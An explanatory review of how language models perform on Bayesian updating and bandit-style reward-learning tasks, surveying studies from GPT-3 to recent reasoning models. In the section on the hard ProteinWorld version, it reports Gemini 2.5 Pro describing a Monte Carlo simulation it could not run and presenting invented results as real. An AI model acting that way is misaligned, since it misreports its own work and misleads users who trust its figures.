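# Bayesian reasoning and reward learning in language models: evidence from behavioural tasks

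## What do these tasks measure, and how is a language model given one?

Bayesian reasoning means revising a belief in response to new evidence by the amount that probability theory prescribes. Reward learning means learning which choices are worth making from the payoffs of one's own earlier choices. Psychologists have studied both for decades with small, controlled tasks. In one, a participant sees coloured balls drawn from one of two urns and judges which urn they came from. In another, the participant chooses between two slot machines a few dozen times and learns which one pays better. The tasks are deliberately artificial so that the experimenter can set every probability and compare the participant's answer with the best possible one. The way the two differ is a clue to how the participant reached their answer.

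Since about 2022, researchers have given the same tasks to language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The tasks are useful for much the same reason as with people. It is hard to work out a large network's decision procedure from the billions of numbers inside it, but researchers can change the odds and observe what the network does.

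### Updating a belief

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, reports asking 160 gynaecologists how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. In her region, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram comes back positive for 90% of the women who have it and 9% of those who do not. Sixty per cent of the gynaecologists believed the answer was 80% to 90%, and another 19% believed it was 1%.

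The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is about 9.2%. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and nine of those ten test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive, so nine of the roughly 98 women who test positive have cancer.

Bayes' rule is the general form of that count. The *prior* is the belief before the evidence, here 1%. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, here 90% if the woman has cancer and 9% if she does not. The *posterior* is the belief after the evidence:

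posterior = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The numerator is the chance of having cancer and testing positive, and the denominator is the chance of testing positive at all. A program that does this calculation exactly for a given task is a *Bayesian oracle*, and experimenters use one as the standard of comparison.

The rule gets simpler in odds. Before the test the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable with cancer as without it (90% against 9%), and this factor of ten is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiply the two and the odds become 10 to 99, which is 9.2% again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and an addition is easy to adjust, because each term can carry a weight of its own:

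log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

For a perfect Bayesian, both weights are 1. The economist David Grether introduced this form in 1980 to describe how people depart from Bayes' rule. An experimenter poses many problems with different priors and evidence, collects the answers, and uses regression to find the a and b that best fit them. *CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychological tasks for language models, applies the same regression (with a constant added) to models' judgements about urns, and reports the two weights as measures of behaviour alongside plain accuracy.

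People commonly depart from Bayes' rule in two ways. In *base-rate neglect*, the weight a is below 1 and the person makes too little use of the prior, as most of the gynaecologists seem to have done. In *conservatism*, the weight b is below 1 and the person responds too little to the evidence. The classic demonstration of conservatism uses two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. Someone chooses a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is 97%. Ward Edwards, the psychologist who pioneered these experiments in the 1960s, reported that most people answer about 70% or 80%. An answer of 75% corresponds to a b of about one third.

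Base-rate neglect and conservatism are compatible, even though people rely too much on the evidence in the first and too little in the second. The weights on the prior and the evidence are separate numbers, and a person can have both below 1. Conservatism is also not universal. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated that its human participants, taken together, gave a weight of 0.68 to the prior and 2.2 to the evidence, which is base-rate neglect combined with the opposite of conservatism.

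Putting various weights into the mammogram problem shows how much they matter:

| Weight on the prior (a) | Weight on the evidence (b) | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 91% |
| 0.68 | 2.2 | 87% |

The last two rows give similar answers for different reasons. A doctor who answers "about 90%" may be ignoring the prior completely, or may be giving it two thirds of its proper weight while greatly overweighting the test result. One problem cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a serious test of updating needs many problems. For the same reason, many urn tasks begin with two equally likely urns. The log of even odds is zero, so the prior drops out of the equation and any remaining error must come from how the respondent handles the evidence.

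### Learning from payoffs

The mammogram problem states all the numbers, but in a *bandit task* the participant has to learn them by choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), a tutorial for psychologists, uses a version with two machines and 1,000 choices. One machine gives a point with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, and the participant knows neither probability at the start.

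Each choice in such a task may earn a point, and it gives information about the chosen machine but not the other. Choosing the option that looks best so far is called *exploitation*, and trying an option to learn about it is called *exploration*. A participant who never explores can get one lucky win from the worse machine and keep choosing it.

The usual description of how people learn here is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learner keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays, and after each reward r changes the estimate for the machine it has just played:

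new V = V + A(r − V)

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The number A, between 0 and 1, is the *learning rate*, the fraction of that error by which the estimate changes. (A is unrelated to the weight a on the prior.) Suppose A is 0.3, the estimate starts at 0, and the machine pays 1. The prediction error is 1, so the estimate rises to 0.30. If the next try pays nothing, the prediction error is −0.30 and the estimate falls by 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.09, to 0.21.

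A Bayesian oracle would update its estimate somewhat differently. If the machine's payout rate never changes, the oracle's estimate depends only on the numbers of wins and losses, not their order. An oracle that began by treating all payout rates as equally plausible would estimate 1/2 after one win and one loss. The Rescorla-Wagner learner ends on 0.21 if the loss came last and on 0.30 if the win did, because a fixed learning rate gives the latest outcome more weight than earlier ones. This can be an advantage when payout rates change without notice.

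An estimate is not yet a choice. For that the standard model adds the *softmax* rule, under which the better-looking option is likelier but not certain to win. With two options the probability of taking the first is

p(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V₁ − V₂)))

where β is the *inverse temperature*, a fitted number that says how consistently the chooser takes the option it values most. Say the machine just described stands at 0.21 and the other, still untried, at 0. With β at 0 the choice is a coin toss. With β at 1 the first machine gets 55% of the choices, with β at 5 it gets 74%, and with β at 20 more than 98%. A human study of learning under uncertainty, *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, uses the same two-option formula and calls β "value sensitivity", which is perhaps the better name.

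Together the two equations form a *cognitive model*, a small set of equations whose parameters describe how the chooser learns and decides. The experimenter fits the model by finding the values of A and β that make the observed choices most probable. These values are meaningful only if the model is roughly right, and Wilson and Collins urge researchers to fit plausible alternatives too. In one alternative, the chooser repeats a choice that was just rewarded and switches after one that was not, with occasional random lapses. Another predicts choices only from how often the chooser has recently taken each option, regardless of reward. An experimenter who doesn't fit this last model could mistake habit for learning, which matters for language models because they tend to repeat text already in their context.

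In a bandit task, the rewards are points in a game. The language model's weights (the numbers inside the network) stay fixed, so any learning shows up as a change in the model's next choice. The term "reward learning" can also refer to a common training method, not covered here, in which developers train a separate network, a reward model, to score a language model's answers and then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher.

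### From laboratory to prompt

The experimenter writes the task out as text, has the language model continue the text, and treats the continuation as the model's choice.

*TextBandit* (2025) gives a good example of such a prompt. Its opening instructions describe the model as a decision-making agent that must choose between slot machine 1 and slot machine 2. A few worked examples follow, and then a list of past results, one per line, in the form "Slot Machine 2 won" or "Slot Machine 1 lost". The prompt ends with a request for the next choice, which the model must answer with only the number 1 or 2. After each answer, a program draws the outcome, adds a line to the history and sends the whole text again. Oddly, one example in the prompt tallies each machine's wins and losses before naming the better one, although the instructions forbid the model to write such a tally.

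The model's weights do not change between choices, so it learns about the machines only from the text in its prompt. This is called *in-context learning*, and it means the experimenter decides what the model can remember. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 25 psychological tasks as interactive environments and ran models in them with five kinds of memory: the current situation only, the full history, the last six events, the six events most similar to the current situation, or summaries of earlier episodes, with each episode ending where something surprising happened. Because the experimenter sets the model's memory, unlike a human participant's, a failure to learn may result from that setting.

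How the model is allowed to answer matters at least as much. A prompt like the one in *TextBandit* allows only a single *token*, the unit of text (a word or a piece of one) that models read and write, so the model must choose based on the history without writing any intermediate steps. With many models, the experimenter can then read off the exact probabilities of "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers repeatedly. Under *extended reasoning*, the model writes a long chain of working before it answers, so it can count the wins, write down Bayes' rule and do the sum. The same model may fail a task in one mode and solve it in the other, so a result is hard to interpret if the mode isn't reported. A good score with extended reasoning could mean that the model weighs evidence well in general, or that it recognised a textbook exercise and recalled the formula.

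Models also differ in their training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, while a *post-trained model* has been trained further to be an assistant or to reason. Given a list of slot-machine results, a base model continues the list as such documents usually continue, which might include imitating a mediocre gambler. A post-trained model is more likely to treat the list as a problem to solve. Results from the two kinds of model should not be pooled, and neither kind should be treated as the "true" model.

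The last design choice is whose history the model is given. In *replay*, the experimenter takes the record of a real person's choices, stops it before each one, and checks how much probability the model gives to what the person did next. In a *closed loop*, the model's own choices determine its later inputs. Cao and colleagues grant that replay is controlled and statistically sound, but explain that it can hide the effects of the model's own unusual choices and keep small errors from compounding, because the model returns to the person's record after every trial. The record may also contain choices that the model would almost never have made.

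Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that was trained further on records of psychological experiments to predict people's choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a reversal task, a bandit in which the better option changes partway through. Under replay, the test scored only the token that stood for the person's choice, with no written reasoning. The paper then had Centaur generate its own choices. In some runs it settled on one option after the first few trials and stuck with it. In others its rate of choosing each option stayed between 40% and 60%, close to chance. These are selected runs, so they do not show how often this happens, but they show that predicting a person's next choice and playing the game as a person would are separate abilities.

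### GPT-3 as a participant

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) set the pattern for this research. It mostly tested "Davinci", the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Binz and Schulz describe GPT-3 as a network taught only to predict text. It answered without extended reasoning and at a temperature of 0, which makes a model return the same answer to the same prompt every time. GPT-3 is long obsolete and its scores are no guide to current models, but the study's design and the doubts Binz and Schulz raised about their own work are still useful.

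Binz and Schulz began with twelve vignettes, short written scenarios from famous experiments. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its other six answers were mistakes that people commonly make. Requiring each answer to be either correct or a common mistake is a lenient standard, since two of the three options on a typical question would meet it. In the Linda problem, which describes a politically active woman, GPT-3 rated "bank teller and active feminist" more probable than "bank teller". Most people do the same, although the first can't be more probable than the second. In the cab problem, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a cab was blue, in a city where 15% of cabs are blue and the rest are green. People tend to neglect the 15%. GPT-3 answered 0.4 (Binz and Schulz, 2022, preprint), and Bayes' rule gives 0.41. On three trick questions that test whether a person overrides a tempting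 first answer, GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three.

Small changes to the problems then undid much of this success. When asked for the probability that the cab was black in a city with only green and blue cabs, GPT-3 answered 0.2. In a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, it had picked the correct pair, A and 7, which most people miss, but it picked A and K when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order. One would expect such errors if GPT-3's training text had included the original puzzles and their solutions. Binz and Schulz thought it likely that the text had included these scenarios or similar ones, and concluded that GPT-3's success on them was hard to interpret.

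So they turned to tasks that a program generates afresh. In the simplest task, the model chose between two described gambles in each of more than 13,000 problems. The measure was *regret*, the expected payoff of the best option minus that of the option chosen. Only the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance, and it did worse than people. It showed three of six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described in people, including a preference for a certain payoff over a risky option with a slightly higher average payoff.

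GPT-3 did better than people in the bandit task, with an average regret of 2.72 against 3.24. This version, the *horizon task*, has four forced choices between two machines, then either one free choice or six. Exploring makes sense only when six choices remain, so comparing the two conditions shows whether participants explore in order to use what they learn. GPT-3's advantage came early in the longer games, when people, unlike GPT-3, use some choices to learn about the machines. People improved more within each game and had caught up by the end. They also favoured the less familiar machine more when the game was long, which is called *directed exploration*. GPT-3 showed no sign of this and ignored the length of the game. GPT-3 also tended to choose whichever machine had appeared more often in the history, which Binz and Schulz attribute partly to its training, since a phrase that has just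 occurred in a text is likely to occur again.

Binz and Schulz credit GPT-3 with rudimentary *random exploration*, meaning some noise in its choices, because it chose the machine with the higher rewards more often as the difference in rewards grew. But at temperature 0 the model makes no random draws, so the variation must have come from differences between the prompts. The safer reading is that GPT-3 used the rewards shown in the prompt and did not explore in any useful sense. It could still have the lower regret because the games were short and the forced choices had already supplied much of the information.

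In the two-stage task, the participant picks a spaceship, which usually flies to its intended planet, and then trades for treasure with an alien on the planet where it lands. The task separates *model-free* learning, which is repeating what was rewarded, from *model-based* learning, which is planning from knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. GPT-3 became less likely to pick the same spaceship again after an unusual flight led to treasure, which is the model-based pattern. It still showed this effect when the cover story was about a musician on a magic carpet, but the corresponding effect after unusual journeys without a reward was no longer statistically significant.

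GPT-3 did worst on the causal task. It read descriptions of 20 wine casks, including which of three substances, A, B and C, each contained, and then a statement of which substances produce which. If A produces both B and C, then finding B in a new cask is evidence that A is there, and therefore C, but adding B by hand is not evidence of either. If instead B produces A, which produces C, then finding B and adding B should lead to the same prediction. People's predictions reflect this difference. GPT-3 made the same predictions whichever causal statement it received, and Binz and Schulz judged that its correct answers when A produced both B and C were probably accidental.

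They also reran three of the tasks with other wordings. GPT-3 stayed above chance in all twelve versions of the bandit task and beat people in eleven. But when they recast the casino as an investment decision and kept the original option labels, it leaned further towards the familiar option. They suggest that text about finance encourages caution. This led them to ask, without settling the question, whether a model that has learned to imitate many writers counts as one participant in an experiment or as many.

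They argued that freshly generated problems cannot have been in the training text. This is true of the particular numbers, so a model cannot be recalling a stored answer, but it may still be familiar with the kind of problem. Many textbooks and websites describe bandit tasks and give advice on how to play them. The prompts from this study have also been public since 2022, so the developers of any later model could have collected them.

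## How accurately do language models update probabilities on new evidence?

GPT-3 answered the cab problem almost correctly, but a single answer to a famous problem doesn't show how accurately a model updates in general. To measure that, researchers collect a model's probabilities on many problems and compare each one with the probability given by Bayes' rule.

Researchers have two ways to work out the probability a model should report. They can fix the prior and the likelihoods in the task itself, as in the mammogram problem, so that there is one correct posterior, which a Bayesian oracle can compute. Or they can ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods and apply Bayes' rule to those, which tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

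A model can pass the test of consistency and fail the test of accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose a model is given no figures about mammograms and estimates that 5% of women have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. By Bayes' rule, these estimates imply that a woman with a positive mammogram has about a 30% chance of having cancer. An answer of 30% would be consistent with the estimates but about three times too high for the women in Gigerenzer's example. If the model answered 9% instead, it would be right about those women, but its answer would not follow from its estimates.

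Self-consistency is often the only standard available, because nobody knows the true likelihoods for most real questions. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, compares the posteriors a model states with those that follow from its own priors. It defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities the model gives when asked and does not assume that these match anything inside the network, which is a sensible caution for all research of this kind.

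### Measuring the distance from the oracle

Researchers also need a single number for how far a model's probabilities are from the correct ones. A common choice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the oracle's probability for a hypothesis, q is the model's, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose the oracle gives two hypotheses 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

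KL = 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 ≈ 0.15

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. A perfect match scores 0, and there is no upper limit. Here are some other answers to the same problem:

| Model's probabilities | KL divergence from 0.7 / 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 1 / 0 | infinite |

The answers 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.7, but the overconfident one scores almost twice as badly, and the score grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, chose the measure partly because of this asymmetry. They argue that in science, discarding a hypothesis that is still viable is worse than being slow to drop a bad one. To avoid infinite scores, they replace a probability of zero with one in a million, so the last answer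 in the table would score about 3.5 nats, and a few answers like that can dominate an average.

### Do the answers behave like probabilities?

Comparing a model with an oracle makes little sense if the model's numbers break the basic rules of probability. The classic check is to look for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent would accept but that loses money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two events, A and B, will occur, and the agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. It should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on B. The two tickets cost 1.10 and together always pay 1, so the agent loses 0.10. A Dutch book exists exactly when the agent's numbers violate an axiom of probability.

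Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. They checked three rules, with ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, an event that includes another must be at least as probable, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, both with reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode.

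Asking each question in a separate chat produced violations in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a higher chance that Russia would control at least 75% of Donbass than at least 70%. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

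The figures for separate chats probably make the models look worse than they are. The test counts any deviation, so a pair of answers like 50% and 55% fails just as the Taiwan pair does. The models also answered with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the same question asked twice could have got two different answers. The good results within one chat are easier to achieve than they look, because a model that has its earlier 35% in the chat only has to subtract it from 1, so they don't show that the model has a stable estimate about Taiwan. But in most updating tasks the prior, the evidence and the answer are all in one prompt, where the stronger models' numbers are coherent enough to compare with an oracle's.

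### Identifying an invented protein

For that comparison, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a game in which the model must work out which protein a scientist has found. A program generates eight fictional proteins, each with eight measurable attributes, and draws random numbers to set how each attribute varies within each protein. The model reads these numbers, a prior, and the results of the experiments so far, then gives a probability for each protein. In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. As with Binz and Schulz's generated tasks, the model may have seen this type of problem before, though not with these numbers.

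A smaller example with four proteins illustrates the calculation. All four have the same prior probability, and the one experiment gives a value of −1.47. Xylocorein has an average of −0.78 on this attribute and a standard deviation of 0.66, so the likelihood of the result is 0.354. Nebulase has an average of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.90, so the likelihood is only 0.012. Cryovitin's average of −0.12 is closer to the result than Nebulase's, but its values vary so little that −1.47 is practically impossible. The result is also practically impossible for the fourth protein. Dividing each likelihood by the total gives posterior probabilities of 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

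Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly and ruled out the right two, but it gave Nebulase more than ten times the correct probability. The KL divergence was about 0.32 nats. With reasoning, it wrote down the formula, computed each likelihood, and matched the oracle to three decimal places.

The full experiment showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B) gave probabilities that moved far from the oracle's after a few experiments. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did no better than guessing. Filbry and colleagues also let a Bayesian oracle choose its own experiments, then compared the final probability it gave the true protein with the probability each model gave. On this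 measure of final success, every model fell short of the oracle by at least 30%.

With reasoning mode on, the two Gemma models and Qwen 3.6 kept their KL divergence close to zero however many experiments they had seen. Gemma 4 31B did as well as the oracle at finding the protein. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model reached its token limit before finishing. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

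The failure without reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that these models haven't learned Bayes' rule. They had to evaluate and combine dozens of likelihoods while writing only the final probabilities, which few statisticians could do in their heads. The comparison does show that an answer given without working can be badly wrong even when the same model can do the exact calculation.

### Twenty questions

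Filbry and colleagues used the game of Twenty Questions to test self-consistency. The model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, and updates a list of candidates as it plays. It judges how well each candidate fits all the answers so far, and a program turns these judgements into probabilities. Separately, the model judges how likely each answer would be for each animal. Multiplying these likelihoods gives the posterior the model should hold.

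Suppose the answers so far are that the animal swims and eats mostly plants, and the only candidates left are the capybara and the brown bear. The model gives these answers likelihoods of 0.9 and 1.0 for the capybara, and 0.6 and 0.5 for the bear. The products are 0.9 and 0.3, so the capybara should get three quarters of the probability. If the model gives it half when judging both answers together, its estimates are inconsistent, regardless of whether the likelihoods are accurate.

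None of the five models stayed consistent for long without reasoning, and the weaker ones ended up assigning almost no probability to the right animal. Reasoning helped all three models that had it, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, some of this improvement could come from a change in how the probabilities were measured. Without reasoning, Filbry and colleagues used the probabilities that the network assigned to the words "Yes" and "No", but with reasoning they asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers. ProteinWorld is stronger evidence that reasoning itself helps, because its models wrote out their probabilities in both modes. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also reports large gains in inference from reasoning.

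### When there is no formula for the answer

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another, the experiments return noisy results, and no formula gives the likelihoods. The practical solution is *Monte Carlo* estimation, in which a program draws many random examples of each protein and averages the probability of the observed results across them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro set this problem up correctly, recognised without any prompting that it had no exact solution, and named Monte Carlo as the right method. It then went wrong in an odd way. It had no means of running a program, but it described the simulation as if it were running one and reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it fell back on rough arguments about which proteins could have produced the results, and ruled out two that were still quite possible. When they gave it a tool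 for running Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the oracle. These are its answers to one problem with four proteins:

| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
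| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| *KL divergence (nats)* | | 1.1 | 4.9 | under 0.01 |

The KL values come from the formula, with each zero replaced by one in a million. They rank the invented simulation well ahead of the rough argument because the measure heavily penalises giving a hypothesis zero probability. But the invented simulation may not be the better answer. It put 85% on a protein that should have had 26%, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt that the figure came from a real calculation. Gemma 4 31B correctly identified that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing a simulation.

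Over the whole set of hard problems, code brought Gemini's divergence and its disadvantage against the oracle close to zero. In some earlier systems for this kind of task, the model does none of the updating. BED-LLM, for example, uses the model only to estimate how likely a particular answer is for a particular animal, and a program does all the Bayesian calculation. In Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues found that the three models with a reasoning mode did about as well when a simple prompt had them carry out the whole procedure themselves.

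### Consistency in models that only predict text

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models for self-consistency. Experimenters cannot simply ask base models for their probabilities, so the team read beliefs from the probabilities that a model gives to different continuations, with no reasoning involved.

One of their examples concerns favourite authors. Say a base model has just read "My favourite author is Jane Austen", and that this makes it three times as likely to continue with "I prefer reading social observers" as it would be if the author were William Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the effect should also work in reverse. Reading "I prefer reading social observers" first should triple the odds that the model names Austen as the favourite author rather than Shakespeare. The calculation has these steps:

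1. Measure how probable the evidence is after each of the two names. The logarithm of the ratio is the *expected update*.
2. Measure the odds of the two names with the evidence in the text and without it. The difference between the logarithms is the *observed update*.
3. Repeat this for other names, subjects, pieces of evidence and opening sentences, 6,460 combinations in all.
4. Compute the correlation between the expected and observed updates. This is the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, or BCC.

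Imran and colleagues tested base models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) with up to about 15 billion parameters. The BCC was above zero for every model and rose with size in nearly every case. For example, it rose from 0.66 to 0.74 between the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Across all the models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

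A model can have a high BCC even if its updates are the wrong size. If every update were exactly a tenth of what it should be, the BCC would still be a perfect 1. The slope of observed against expected updates does measure size, and it plays the same role as the weight b on the evidence in Grether's equation. The slope was below 1 for every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 for the smallest and largest models of each family. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three. Models also often updated in the wrong direction. The largest Qwen model updated in the right direction in 76% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance.

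This apparently strong conservatism may come partly from the method. The slope was lower when the evidence was less probable as text, and many of the evidence sentences were long and improbable. If the probabilities of such sentences are noisy measures of what the model takes them to imply, the noise alone would flatten the slope. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open. They also warn that the probability of a phrase may be a poor measure of a belief that would guide action.

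The finding about model size depends heavily on the measure. An earlier abstract of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reported the opposite, that larger models were less coherent, using the average squared difference between expected and observed updates. A model that gives every word the same probability gets a perfect score on this measure, because its expected and observed updates are both zero. Larger models tend to make more confident predictions, so they have more room for error. The correlation avoids this problem but ignores the size of the updates.

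### When an inconsistent update is the better one

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that following Bayes' rule more closely often doesn't improve a model's judgements when the rule is applied to the model's own beliefs. They treat a language model as an *information processing rule*, meaning anything that takes in a prior and evidence and returns a new belief. They call the deviation of that new belief from the Bayesian one the *information processing gap*. Filbry and colleagues describe this gap as the KL divergence between the model's stated posterior and the product of its stated prior and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses.

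Chen and colleagues tested several ways of having models take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic, which often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers conclude that some of the models' probability estimates about the world are wrong, and that exact calculation carries those errors into the answer.

In the mammogram problem, for example, a model might correctly put the prior at 1% and the detection rate at 90%, but put the false alarm rate at 50% instead of 9%. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1.8% from these estimates. If the model's training data included many articles explaining that the answer is about one in ten, it may output 10% instead. That answer is inconsistent with its stated likelihoods but much closer to the true 9.2%. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes the more general point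 that the loss used to judge information processing rules reflects agreement with the prior and the likelihood, not closeness to the truth.

This result can be reconciled with that of Filbry and colleagues, whose models performed much worse when they departed from Bayes' rule. In ProteinWorld, the model is given the true likelihoods, so departing from the rule can only hurt on average. Twenty Questions uses the model's own likelihoods, but they concern simple facts, such as whether an otter swims, and a language model also supplies the answers. The likelihoods are therefore probably good, and calculating with them improves performance. A large information processing gap suggests a problem with either the update or the beliefs that went into it.

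### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Bayesian updating gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence arrives in, and researchers can test whether a language model does too without knowing the correct probability. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that a strong piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 9 and a weak one multiplies them by 1.5. The probability of guilt should rise from 50% to 93%, passing through 90% if the strong evidence comes first and 60% if the weak evidence does.

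In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with real trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose proceedings were published from 1674 to 1913. A language model acted as the court, reading the evidence in three rounds and deciding after each whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first in one condition and last in the other. The six models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS 120B, and two Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS are built to reason before answering, unlike the Llama models.

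All six models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first. When weak evidence followed, conviction rates fell sharply, by more than Bayesian updating allows. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the effect.

Some differences between the conditions are legitimate. Under the Bayesian instructions, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after the first round when the strongest evidence came first and in 22% when it came last, but the court had read different evidence in each condition by then. The verdicts need to agree only after the last round. A fall in conviction rates can also be correct, since the evidence at the end of the prosecution's order may favour the defence. It is most clearly an error when the late evidence still points weakly to guilt. Such evidence should raise the probability of guilt a little, as in the example above, so a court that becomes less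 certain of guilt may be averaging the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up.

Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the results to a bias towards first impressions, in which the models discount later evidence that conflicts with what they have already concluded. This would explain the higher conviction rates when the strong evidence comes first. It fits less well with the sharp fall, because under such a bias, conflicting evidence that comes later should have little effect. Verdicts are also a coarse measure of belief. If a court convicts above 90%, a slip from 91% to 89% changes the verdict. Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' stated probabilities with approximate Bayesian ones on trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The correlation was moderate for the large models and weaker for the small ones.

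### Why the studies seem to disagree

Differences in test conditions explain much of the conflict between these studies, which variously find that models update exactly, too little or far too much, and that they get better or worse with size. One such difference is whether the models could reason before answering. Near-exact results come from models that could write out the calculation on a problem with all the numbers supplied. Imran and colleagues' base models had no opportunity to do this. Reasoning may help less with the Old Bailey trials, which supply no numbers to calculate with.

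How an experimenter asks for a belief can matter as much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed up to 100 flips of a biased coin to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. All seven were post-trained as assistants and answered without reasoning. An oracle that starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so its estimate after 8 heads in 10 flips is 75%. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

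This seems to conflict with the conservatism that Imran and colleagues found in models from the same two families, but the prompt may have contributed to the apparent overconfidence. The experimenters asked the models to "Predict the next flip", with heads and tails as the options, and took the probability on the word "heads" as the model's estimate. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads. A model that knew the coin's exact bias and answered the question as asked could therefore put nearly all its probability on heads and look overconfident. Post-training may also contribute, as Samanta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it makes models more overconfident.

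In another task from Samanta and colleagues, whether a larger model came closer to the oracle depended on which probability the experimenters asked for. The models read a person's film ratings, judged which of four types of user the person was, and predicted the person's rating of one more film. Distance from the oracle was measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the Qwen models with 3 and 32 billion parameters, it fell from 61 to 47 for the type of user but rose from 37 to 66 for the predicted rating. The rating prediction put the models at a slight disadvantage, because the oracle knew how each type's ratings were spread and the models knew only the averages, but this disadvantage was the same for all the models.

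Models can also underuse one source of evidence while handling another reasonably well. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B, which has no built-in reasoning mode, what cards its poker opponent might hold. Its 1,084 answers were closer to what the visible cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's bets implied together, though the difference was small (0.014 on a measure related to KL divergence). The model isn't told how likely a bet is given a hand, so it has to infer this from how people play.

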